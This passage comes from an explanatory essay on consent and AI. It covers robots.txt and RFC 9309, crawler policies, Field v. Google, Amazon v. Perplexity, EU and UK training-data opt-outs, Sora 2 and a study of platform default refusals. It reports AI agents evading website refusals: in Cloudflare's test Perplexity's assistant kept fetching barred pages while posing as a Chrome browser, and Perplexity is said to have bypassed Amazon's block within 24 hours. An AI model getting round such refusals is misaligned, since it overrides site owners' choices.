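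*RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) turned these conventions into a proposed internet standard. It also specifies what a crawler should do when it finds no rules. If the site has no robots.txt file, the crawler may read everything. If a server error keeps the crawler from reading the file, it must assume that the owner has barred it from the whole site, although after about 30 days it may treat the file as missing. This is sensible because the owner may have written rules that the crawler can't see. But an owner who has never heard of robots.txt has no file, so the standard gives crawlers the same access to her site as to the site of an owner who deliberately chose to let everyone in.

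The standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". When a page requires authorisation, such as a password, the server refuses to send it to anyone who lacks it. Robots.txt leaves the page open and relies on the crawler to stay away. It can also expose pages, because anyone can read the file, and a line barring crawlers from the customer pages reveals where they are. Koster and colleagues advise owners who need protection to use a proper security measure. A June 2022 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2022), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, described rules that crawlers are "expected to obey". The final text changed this to "requested to honor".

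### Why search engines obeyed

Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Other webmasters contributed, and the people who wrote crawlers agreed to follow it. Koster warned in his 1994 description that nobody enforced the rules and that future crawlers might not follow them. Even so, robots.txt worked as an informal standard for more than 20 years.

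Search engines had good reasons to obey robots.txt. The file steered their crawlers away from useless pages, such as an online calendar that generates a new page for every future day. Losing one site among millions hardly affects a search engine, while an angry owner could block its computers or sue. Most owners wanted to appear in search results, so they had no wish to refuse crawlers. Advertisers, by contrast, lost revenue every time they obeyed a Do Not Track signal.

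AI assistants weaken this bargain for both sides. If an assistant answers a question about the potter's bowls without sending anyone to her site, she gains less by letting it read her pages. The company that runs the assistant may also lose more by obeying her robots.txt file, because hers may be the only page that answers its user's question.

### Field v. Google and the owner who never heard of the tag

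The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada treated an owner's failure to object as permission in *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, wrote 51 works over three days in January 2004 and put them on his own website, with a robots.txt file that allowed every crawler. Google's search results linked to his pages and also had "Cached" links to copies that Google had stored. An owner could remove the "Cached" link and stay in the search results by adding a "no-archive" tag to a page, which took a few seconds. Field knew this and deliberately left the tag out. He then sued for $2.55 million, and the court found that he had set out to "manufacture a claim".

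The court ruled for Google on several grounds, including fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from someone's behaviour. Field knew that Google would show the copies unless he added the tag, and he chose not to add it. The court also accepted that Google could not ask every site owner for permission.

Field's silence comes close to meeting Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. Field knew what his silence would lead to, he knew how to refuse, and refusing was easy and harmless. He had no deadline for objecting, but a late objection still worked, since Google removed the links as soon as it learned of the lawsuit.

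Suppose the potter has never heard of the tag. Her pages lack it, as Field's did, so Google cannot distinguish her case from his by crawling them. But the court inferred Field's permission from his deliberate choice to leave the tag out, and she made no such choice. The point that Google cannot ask everybody still applies. That may be a good reason to let a search engine copy pages without consent, but it does not show that she consented.

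Later courts have mostly kept to this limit. In a 2008 case against Yahoo and Microsoft, an author named Parker admitted he had deliberately not used robots.txt, and the judge treated this as conclusive, according to Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines Part II* (2008). Pinsent Masons quotes the judge as writing that silence may amount to a licence "especially where the plaintiff knows of the defendant's use and encourages it".

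The news clipping service Meltwater copied Associated Press stories and argued that the agency had licensed this by not blocking it in robots.txt, whether or not the agency knew about the copying. The court rejected this argument in 2013 because it would make copyright holders police the use of their own work (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). The court also objected that such a licence would cover every crawler, whether or not its use was fair, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights*. Techdirt worried that the ruling would make it harder to run a search engine, but a search engine can still rely on fair use, as Google did against Field, without claiming that every owner has agreed.

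Pomerantz (2025) considers whether failing to opt out could license the use of a page to train an AI model, even though the page's owner may not realise that anyone is copying it. Under the reasoning in *Field*, failing to opt out could license this use only if the owner knew about the training and how to refuse it.

A site owner who refuses crawlers in robots.txt may get less legal protection than she expects. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken a US law against bypassing technical protections by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. In December 2025 the court rejected this argument and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). The ruling decided only whether robots.txt counts as a technical protection under that law. A company that copies pages despite a refusal cannot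 claim that the owner gave permission, and it still has to defend the copying under copyright law.

### When a user sends the program

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether a potter delivers to Leeds, and the assistant opens the potter's delivery page. RFC 9309 defines crawlers as "automated clients" and gives the example of a search engine that follows links. It also gives the example of a browser, a client that displays a page to a person. The assistant's visit is automated like a crawler's, but it involves only one page, which the assistant opens at a person's request.

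AI companies reasonably compare the visit to a browser's, because the user could have opened the page herself and robots.txt has never applied to people using browsers. The potter can answer that the user never sees her page, so she loses the chance to sell the user something else. A useful test is who chose the pages. If the user gave the address, the program is doing a browser's job. If she asked for the cheapest blue bowl in England and the program followed links through 200 shops, it was crawling, even though a person started it, because a person starts every crawler.

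At the end of 2025, the main AI companies used different names for different jobs, and their published policies differed most on visits at a user's request:

| Company | Training | Search | Visit at a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot follows robots.txt | OAI-SearchBot follows it | ChatGPT-User: the rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot follows it | Claude-SearchBot follows it | Claude-User follows it |
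| Google | Owners can refuse under the name Google-Extended | Googlebot follows it | Generally ignores it |
| Perplexity | Says it does not crawl to train foundation models | PerplexityBot follows it | Perplexity-User generally ignores it |

Separate names in robots.txt let a site owner refuse AI training and stay in search results. Google-Extended, which is a robots.txt name rather than a crawler, lets owners keep pages fetched by Googlebot out of the training of Google's Gemini models. But owners could not use it to refuse the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, because those came under Googlebot.

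*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, as evidence that agents ignore robots.txt. The makers of six agents stated that their crawlers respect the file, and the makers of 16 made no clear statement. But the survey counted statements, and an agent without a published policy may still comply.

Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University followed 130 self-identified bots for 40 days while changing the robots.txt rules. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the fourth quarter of 2024.

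In 2025 Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking bots, set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers from them, and asked Perplexity's assistant what was on them. The assistant answered in detail. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, visits continued from a program that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped after reading that crawlers were barred. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page for a user is not crawling.

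### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity again relied on the user's request in its dispute with Amazon. Its Comet browser includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a website from the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity not to operate its AI products in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

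PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleged it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon said it complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive in September. In a formal letter on October 31, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop, arguing that Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Perplexity answered that users' passwords stay on their own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Amazon sued in November.

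Amazon had explicitly refused in conversation, by letter and in code. The dispute was over whether that refusal counted when Amazon's own customer had said yes.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts while the case went on. Wilson Sonsini notes that she considered it a close question. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Chesney followed a 2016 appeals court ruling on Power Ventures, a social network that accessed Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. Perplexity likewise had only the users' permission. Chesney's order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it the following week, according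 to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4 without deciding whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, because it saw the user, not Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains how the judges reached that view from the way the Assistant works:

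1. A user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. Her browser, running on her own computer, loads the page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
5. Her browser carries them out on Amazon's site.

Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The law also applies only to a person, and the judges held that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The *Field* court reasoned similarly 20 years earlier, when it held that a person who clicked a "Cached" link, not Google, made the copy that appeared on her screen.

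The judges also worried that Amazon's reading might make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in, because the law also carries criminal penalties. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since it consisted partly of the claim that the Assistant might not pick the best price. MediaPost quotes Judge Milan Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity's position in court, called the outcome legally and technically right.

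### What the ruling leaves undecided

The case continues. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists the issues that the appeals court did not decide, including whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, whether Amazon's losses reached the $5,000 that the law requires, and whether an AI company can be liable for its agent under other laws.

The court also left open what happens when an AI company has more control over its agent, or when the company's own servers contact the website. That could matter for Muse, which runs on Meta's cloud computers rather than its user's laptop. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that agents are increasingly moving to such servers, which makes where the software runs a poor basis for a lasting rule. It would be odd if a user who told an agent to buy a kettle needed Amazon's permission only because the agent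 ran on a company's servers instead of the user's laptop.

Wu proposes that an agent's right to enter a site should depend on whom it is acting for. An agent that buys a kettle for a user would have the same right of entry as the user. If the agent's maker also used the visit to collect prices for its own database, that part would need the shop's permission. This fits ordinary ideas about delegation better than the court's test, but it is harder for a shop to apply because the shop sees only the agent's requests, not the user's instruction. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests on its own servers and learn the rest through a lawsuit, which is realistic for Amazon but not for a small seller such as a potter.

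Under Wu's proposal, websites would mainly use contracts and technical blocks to keep agents out. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Contracts worked for LinkedIn in an earlier dispute. In 2022, the data company hiQ won a ruling that copying public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. HiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

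Amazon has since turned to contract law. In August it asked the appeals judges to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). After the judges declined in September, Amazon filed a revised complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading them, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). After Meta declined its request to take the Amazon store out of Muse, Amazon also began showing Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

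Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. This is an opt-out rule that also requires agents to identify themselves. The rule is reasonable, and it would apply to Amazon too, whose "Buy for Me" agent shops on other retailers' sites.

Using contracts to keep agents out also raises a consent problem, because hardly anyone reads conditions of use. Kadaboina built a system at a consumer technology company that recorded which version of the terms each user had accepted, and found that people spent a median of under four seconds on the terms screen. If accepting terms this way counts as a customer's promise to keep agents out, Amazon is relying on much the same kind of weak consent that Robb gave Muse when he clicked "always allow".

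It also puts the customer at risk. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He sees why the law might back a refusal as clear as Amazon's. But he says that if every website could make its refusals binding by contract, people might have to check whether they have permission before visiting any site. He adds that website owners tend to claim more control than they need.

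### A new signal for AI use

Robots.txt lets a site owner state which pages a crawler may visit, but not what its operator may do with them afterwards. Page tags like the one Field left out can state some limits on later use, and a 2024 proposal to the IETF would make them a formal standard. In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to design a signal about how AI systems use content.

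The group divided the work into two documents. One defines the uses that an owner can allow or refuse, such as training a general-purpose model, and the other explains how to attach her choice to a page. She could put it in a header that her server sends with the page, or in robots.txt with a line such as:

`Content-Usage: train-ai=n`

The group had aimed to finish by August 2025, but at the end of that year both documents were still drafts. As with Do Not Track, its members found it hard to agree on definitions. Search was particularly hard to define because search engines now use AI to rank pages and to write answers from them.

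Unlike RFC 9309, which lets a crawler go ahead when there is no rule, the drafts treat a missing preference as unknown and leave the decision to whatever law applies. The signal could therefore be useful in Europe, where copyright owners can opt their works out of automated copying. Compliance would otherwise be voluntary, as it is with robots.txt. The drafts also cover only what companies do with content, so the potter could use them to keep her photographs out of a training set but not to turn away an agent trying to buy a bowl.

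## AI training data and the right to opt out

Copyright is ordinarily an opt-in rule. Nobody may copy a novel until the copyright owner agrees, and an owner who does nothing keeps all her rights. Companies that train AI models copy text and pictures from millions of owners, and most of these companies would prefer an opt-out rule. Google tried an opt-out rule with library books long before companies trained chatbots on the web.

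### Google Books

In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of several large research libraries so that people could search the text. Millions of the books were still copyrighted, and Google did not ask the copyright owners for permission. In August 2005 it offered to skip any book whose publisher sent in the title, but authors and publishers still sued that autumn.

The two sides later proposed a settlement. Google would pay at least $45 million for the books it had already scanned and pass on 63% of its future revenue from the project. It could show a book still on sale only if the owner agreed, but it could sell access to an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. Because the case was a class action, the deal would bind most people who owned a US copyright in a book unless they opted out, which about 6,800 did. The authors' lawyers regarded the objections as few for a class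 of hundreds of thousands or even millions.

The federal judge Denny Chin refused to approve the deal in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc* (2011). His objections included the monopoly Google would gain over unclaimed books and the way the deal treated people who did not respond. The authors' lawyers had pointed out that many members of any class action never respond. Chin answered that silent members ordinarily give up only a claim for past harm, but in this case they would also be giving Google a licence to use their work in future.

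Chin also noted that neither side had much incentive to look for missing owners, because fewer opt-outs would leave Google with more unclaimed books to exploit. An author from Texas had written to the court about a memoir her grandfather self-published in 1988. Google would probably fail to trace the publisher and would treat the book as an orphan, although the family knew that his three daughters owned it. Chin thought an opt-in settlement would meet many of the objections and urged the parties to consider one.

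Google and the Authors Guild never reached an opt-in settlement over Google's book scanning. In 2013 Judge Denny Chin ruled instead that scanning the books and showing short extracts was fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Google therefore needed no licence to build a search index, but it could not treat owners' silence as permission to sell whole books. American AI companies now defend training as fair use too. Where that defence succeeds, a company may copy a work even if its owner has objected, so an opt-out works only if the company chooses to honour it.

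### The European veto

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information. To opt out under Article 4(3), rightholders must have "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out.

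Legislators agreed on this text three years before ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued since about whether training a model is text and data mining. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, concluded that the exception generally covers training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges have yet to rule and do not have to follow him. He also thought they should not answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the articles of the Hungarian publisher suing it. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

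The publisher mainly objected to Gemini fetching its articles from the web to answer users' questions. Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles free to read implicitly licenses this use. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected this argument. In his view, a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but it can infringe the publisher's rights if it bypasses a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original.

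Under Article 4, an owner who says nothing has not agreed to anything. The law permits the copying and gives her a veto, which is how Manson understood opt-out organ donation. The veto is of little use to an owner who can't risk using it. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers, for example, may hesitate to refuse it anything. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, something no competition authority has found.

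Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who markets a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a policy for identifying and complying with reservations of rights. The Commission's AI Office enforces this and was due to gain its full powers in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Developers must also publish a summary of their training data that lists the top 10% of the web domains they copied from. A potter's small shop would probably not be on that list, so she could not tell from it whether a company had copied her pages before or after she opted out. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions on request, but does not require it.

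### What counts as machine-readable

European courts have disagreed about whether an owner's plain-English notice, such as "no data mining" at the bottom of a web page, is "machine-readable". The best-known case concerns LAION, a German non-profit organisation that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. To check that each caption fitted its image, LAION downloaded the image and ran it through a model. Robert Kneschke sued after LAION downloaded one of his photographs from the site of an agency whose terms prohibited automated copying.

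Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal*, and Paul Keller, in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, between them describe five rulings:

| Court | Where the refusal was | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | The agency's plain-language terms | Possibly |
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | A robots.txt file that barred only certain AI crawlers | No |
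| Budapest Court of Appeal, December 2024 | A robots.txt file, in a case about a search engine | Yes |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | A plain-language policy on a public web page | It could |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | The same agency terms | No |

The second Hamburg court held that a refusal must be in a form that software can interpret and act on without human help. It applied this test to the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copies. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* notes that Kneschke had not shown that software could do this at the time. Keller doubts that a court would rule the same way on copying done in 2025. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will rule on the case on December 17, 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

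In 2026, a company that sells language models would struggle to argue that its software cannot understand a refusal written in plain language. A better objection is that owners phrase their refusals vaguely. The agency's terms never mentioned data mining, so even a person would have had to work out whether they covered it. But developers would probably lose very little by accepting plain-language terms. Lawenda searched the terms pages of websites in five countries and found refusals of data mining or AI training on less than 0.1% of sites in each.

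National laws add to the confusion because they differ on the form an opt-out must take. In Germany, an opt-out for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, a structured description attached to the content, while Slovak law does not require any particular form. An author whose stories appear on websites in all three countries might have validly opted out in one but not in another.

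The only opt-out format settled in official guidance so far is robots.txt. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, AI companies promise to use crawlers that follow it, and to respect other suitable formats once a standards body or an EU process has approved them. The Commission said it would publish a list of approved formats and review it at least every two years, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It had not published the list by October 2026.

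Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, complains in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that AI companies do not respect the tools that exist. It wants a common standard and an EU register of opt-outs. The technology industry also wants a standard but fears one that doesn't work. Wham (2026) warns in *Copyright & AI* that requiring unworkable opt-out formats would make AI development harder and more expensive.

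The whole rule may change. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing the directive and took comments on copyright and AI until November 3. Two weeks later, eleven EU governments called for new copyright rules, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

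### Britain considers an opt-out and drops it

Britain left the EU before the directive took effect, and its own exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government set out four options and said it preferred a rule like the EU's. This would let companies train on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner had reserved their rights, and would require companies to be more open about what they used.

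The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI received 11,520 responses, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*. Among people who answered the online questionnaire, 88% wanted AI companies to be required to license copyrighted work in every case, and only 3% chose the government's preferred option, which would allow training unless rights holders opted out. On the day the consultation closed, more than a thousand musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios in protest.

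Those percentages show that the people the opt-out was supposed to satisfy did not want it. They do not measure the opinion of the public, or even of authors in general, because people who felt threatened had much more reason to fill in the form. Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a House of Lords committee urged the government to rule out an opt-out exception for commercial use. In its own report that month, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option and proposed no replacement, so the existing law remains in force. That law has limited effect on AI companies, because they can avoid buying British licences by training their models abroad.

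### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on September 30, 2025, along with an app for sharing the results. Users could put a living person's face into a video only if that person had opted in by recording themselves for the app and choosing who could use the recording. Film and television characters, however, could appear unless their owners opted out. Within hours, users had filled the app with videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu.

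Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rightsholders would get finer control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", and that OpenAI would try to share revenue with them. The protests continued. Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios, argued that OpenAI, not rightsholders, was responsible for preventing infringement. Later that month CODA, a trade group of Japanese publishers and studios, wrote to OpenAI that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a company cannot escape liability by accepting objections afterwards.

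The default rules protected dead people less than living ones. Users could generate videos of historical figures without permission, and some made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October, OpenAI stopped allowing videos of King at his estate's request, and said that representatives of other recently deceased people could also ask it to block the use of those people's likenesses.

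The Sora episode weakens the claim that opt-in is unworkable, since OpenAI had built an opt-in system for faces before the launch and promised something similar for characters within days of it. But the episode is a poor guide to how an ordinary copyright owner would fare, because the objectors included some of the world's largest entertainment companies and they knew about Sora from the wide press coverage. An illustrator with a little-known comic strip would first have to find out that her characters were in the app.

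Altman's change also applied only to what users could generate. A filter can block a request for Pikachu, but the model has still learned from any pictures of Pikachu in its training data. CODA asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission, and the new controls did not address that.

### Who sets the signal

Europe's opt-out rests on the assumption that each owner makes a decision. Marcin Lawenda of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center tested that assumption in October 2026. Lawenda took the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is the main source of web data for AI training. Lawenda then used a crawler to check robots.txt and several other places on each site for a refusal of AI training. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 had refused, or about 1.3%. The rate ranged from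 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Lawenda compared each robots.txt file with the standard templates of shop platforms and hosting companies to find out who had written the refusals. Some companies insert a refusal by default, while others leave it to the customer to switch one on. A file that matched no template but was identical on several sites had probably come from a plug-in or a copied list. Lawenda counted the rest as individual files.

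Refusals that a company had inserted by default made up 78% of the Czech total and 71% of the Slovak one, and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries. The effect of the default is clearest in the share of each company's sites that refuse:

| Company | Setting | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | Refuses unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
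| Shoptet, a Czech shop platform, in its three main countries | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt | Owner must switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Owner must switch it on | 0.19% |

Experiments with defaults typically find a gap of about 27 percentage points, and the gap here is at least 58. But this comparison is not an experiment, and people who rent an online shop from Shoptet may differ from Cloudflare's customers. Some Cloudflare customers also block AI crawlers inside Cloudflare's network, which doesn't show up in the files Lawenda collected. Even so, Czech shopkeepers seem unlikely to be thirty times as worried about AI training as everyone else.

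Lawenda looked up old copies of 25 Shoptet shops, and on 23 of them the refusal had appeared between mid-August and mid-September 2026, evidently because Shoptet had released an update. Lawenda also opened a trial shop and found that the default settings allowed search, left AI answers undecided and refused AI training. Only about 1% of Shoptet's shops carried a line that allowed all three uses. Without the refusals from Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to the German rate.

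Very few owners seem to have written a refusal themselves. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences between files, such as blank lines, individual files accounted for at most 0.44% of sites in any country, and a program had generated some of those too. Large sites refused more often, at 31.3% of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000. Large sites are more likely to have staff who know that the setting exists, but their content may also be worth more to AI developers, and small shops may prefer to be visible to AI search. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

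The true refusal rates are probably somewhat higher than the lists made from Common Crawl suggest, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and so rarely archives sites that bar its crawler. Lawenda measured this gap using a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so refusals were still rare in the random sample.

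### Delegated consent

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users "delegated consent". The term overstates the users' role, because someone who delegates a decision, for example by signing a power of attorney, knows that she is doing it. Suppose the potter closes her own website and opens a shop on a platform like Shoptet. She has chosen a shopping cart and a way to take payments, but has not thought about AI training. If the platform refuses training in her name, the refusal shows an AI company only what the platform prefers.

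European courts have not decided whether a refusal set by a platform's default is valid. The directive requires an express reservation by the rightholder, and a developer could argue, as advertisers did about Internet Explorer 10, that a signal a company sets for everybody does not express any individual's choice. The Hamburg appeal court counted the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own, but the two had a contract. Platform defaults account for 15% to 78% of all refusals, depending on the country, so a ruling either way would settle the status of thousands of sites.

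Developers ought to honour these refusals in the meantime because, as with browser signals, a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than mistaken consent. The argument is weaker when a default also blocks AI assistants, because the potter may lose customers who would have found her bowls through one. Shoptet's default leaves open whether assistants are blocked, while IdoSell's blocks AI robots more broadly. Lawenda adds that such defaults affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains available for training models in those languages.

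A platform that sets no rule on AI training still makes a choice for its customers, because their sites stay open to training without any decision by them. Lawenda describes three designs. The platform can refuse training by default and tell owners, ask each new owner, or leave the refusal setting off for owners to find. Most owners never act under the third design, so in practice it favours AI developers. Asking gets the owner's actual answer and takes one click during setup. Cloudflare has asked owners this when they add a new domain since July 2025. A question at setup doesn't reach owners who signed up earlier, and a disclosed default refusal suits them better.

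### Copies, authors and models that cannot forget

Even a valid refusal that a potter writes herself in her site's robots.txt file covers only addresses on that site. If a customer posts her photograph of a bowl on a forum, or a magazine reprints it online, a crawler can take the picture from there. Copies that archives made before she refused also remain.

The Commission has been studying a register that would identify works by their content. An owner would submit a work, such as a photograph, and the register would store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the content. A developer could then compute the fingerprint of every item in its training set and remove the matches, wherever they came from. Such systems already find copies of songs and videos on large platforms, but they would probably do worse with paraphrased or translated text.

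A register also fails to protect owners who have never heard of it, which is the problem Chin saw in the Google Books settlement. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission therefore describes the register as a "complementary means" of opting out. If developers treated it as the only valid way to opt out, registration would amount to such a formality.

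Another weakness is that website owners often did not write what is on their sites. A freelance journalist cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt, and a poet whose work appears on a fan's page may not know the page exists. Robots.txt also cannot record that a forum's thousand contributors disagree about AI training. As a result, work by an author who objects may appear on a site with no restrictions, and a publisher may refuse the use of an article that its academic author wants used as widely as possible.

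The hardest problem is honoring an opt-out that arrives after a model has been trained. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers in response to each passage of text. No single number holds the potter's page, so nobody can delete it the way Google deleted its stored copies of Blake Field's stories. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the page, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, but testers have often recovered material that these methods were supposed to remove. Developers also cannot recall copies of a model they have released for anyone to download.

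A late opt-out therefore affects only models that do not exist yet. The refusals that appeared on Shoptet's shops in the late summer of 2026 did not affect the models that companies had already trained on those shops. An objector in Simmons's boardroom knows when the time for objecting ends, but for many owners it ended years ago, before anyone had told them about it.

Copyright gives owners some protection after training, whether or not they opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court held that the exception for text and data mining does not cover memorisation, although Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) points out that the judgment accepts training that does not result in memorisation. Under this ruling, songwriters have a claim if a model reproduces their lyrics word for word, but not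 if their songs merely helped it learn to write similar ones.

### Asking millions of owners

Developers reply that an opt-in rule would be impossible to follow. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy paper that Meta paid for, argues that Europe's opt-out spares AI companies from licensing "every single piece of content" while letting owners keep control of their work. At five minutes a site, writing to the owners of the 3.4 million sites in Lawenda's crawl would take one person more than 140 working years, and the crawl's site lists cover under a third of the registered domains in each country. An AI agent could send the messages in days, but then every developer would be sending millions of unsolicited emails, many of them to site owners who have no right to license what is on their pages.

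The difficulty of asking everyone for permission is a reason to look for an alternative on the open web, but it does not excuse a developer from asking the owner of a large collection, such as a record company. Developers can negotiate with a news publisher or picture agency as they would with any supplier, and several have done so. A collecting society such as GEMA, which brought the Munich case, can license the songs of thousands of writers in one contract.

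Opt-in would not require letters to small sites either, because the signal that Shoptet's shops use to refuse training can also permit it, and crawlers can read both equally easily. But developers would lose the material of people who never touch the setting. On Lawenda's figures, at most about 2% of a company's sites refuse when the owner has to switch the refusal on, and about 1% of Shoptet's shops allow everything when the platform has refused for them. An opt-out rule would therefore leave developers with nearly all of the web and an opt-in rule with very little of it, almost regardless of what the owners want.

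Developers have to defend the opt-out by the value of training, because they cannot treat owners' silence as consent. Biga does this. He rejects the usual talk of balance and describes a trade-off in which easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners. He asks whether strengthening creators' position is worth a significant loss of economic growth, and notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces. His case is coherent, but it depends on how large the benefits are and who receives them. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator bears a cost that rules about copying in its output may never address.

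Jeffrey Zeldman, a web designer at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, defends the opt-out from the owners' side. In *Your opt-innie wants to talk to your opt-outtie*, he argues that opt-in means little when a platform cannot control who scrapes its pages. He thinks big AI companies will take the content anyway, but that a written refusal is "a red line" they may be sued for crossing. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a setting today, but it is less convincing as an argument about what the law should be, because a legal opt-in rule would make refusal the default for every page, including those of people who had never heard of the setting.

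## What happened when agents approached people who had not asked

People notice when an agent emails them, orders from their shop or publishes an article about them, though they may never learn that a company has trained a model on their photographs. Since late 2025, several people have publicly described their experiences with such agents. Nobody counts how often agents approach strangers, so these accounts make up most of the evidence. People who were pleased, or who deleted the message and forgot it, seldom write about it. The accounts can therefore show what agents have done to strangers, but not how often they do it or what a typical stranger thinks of it.

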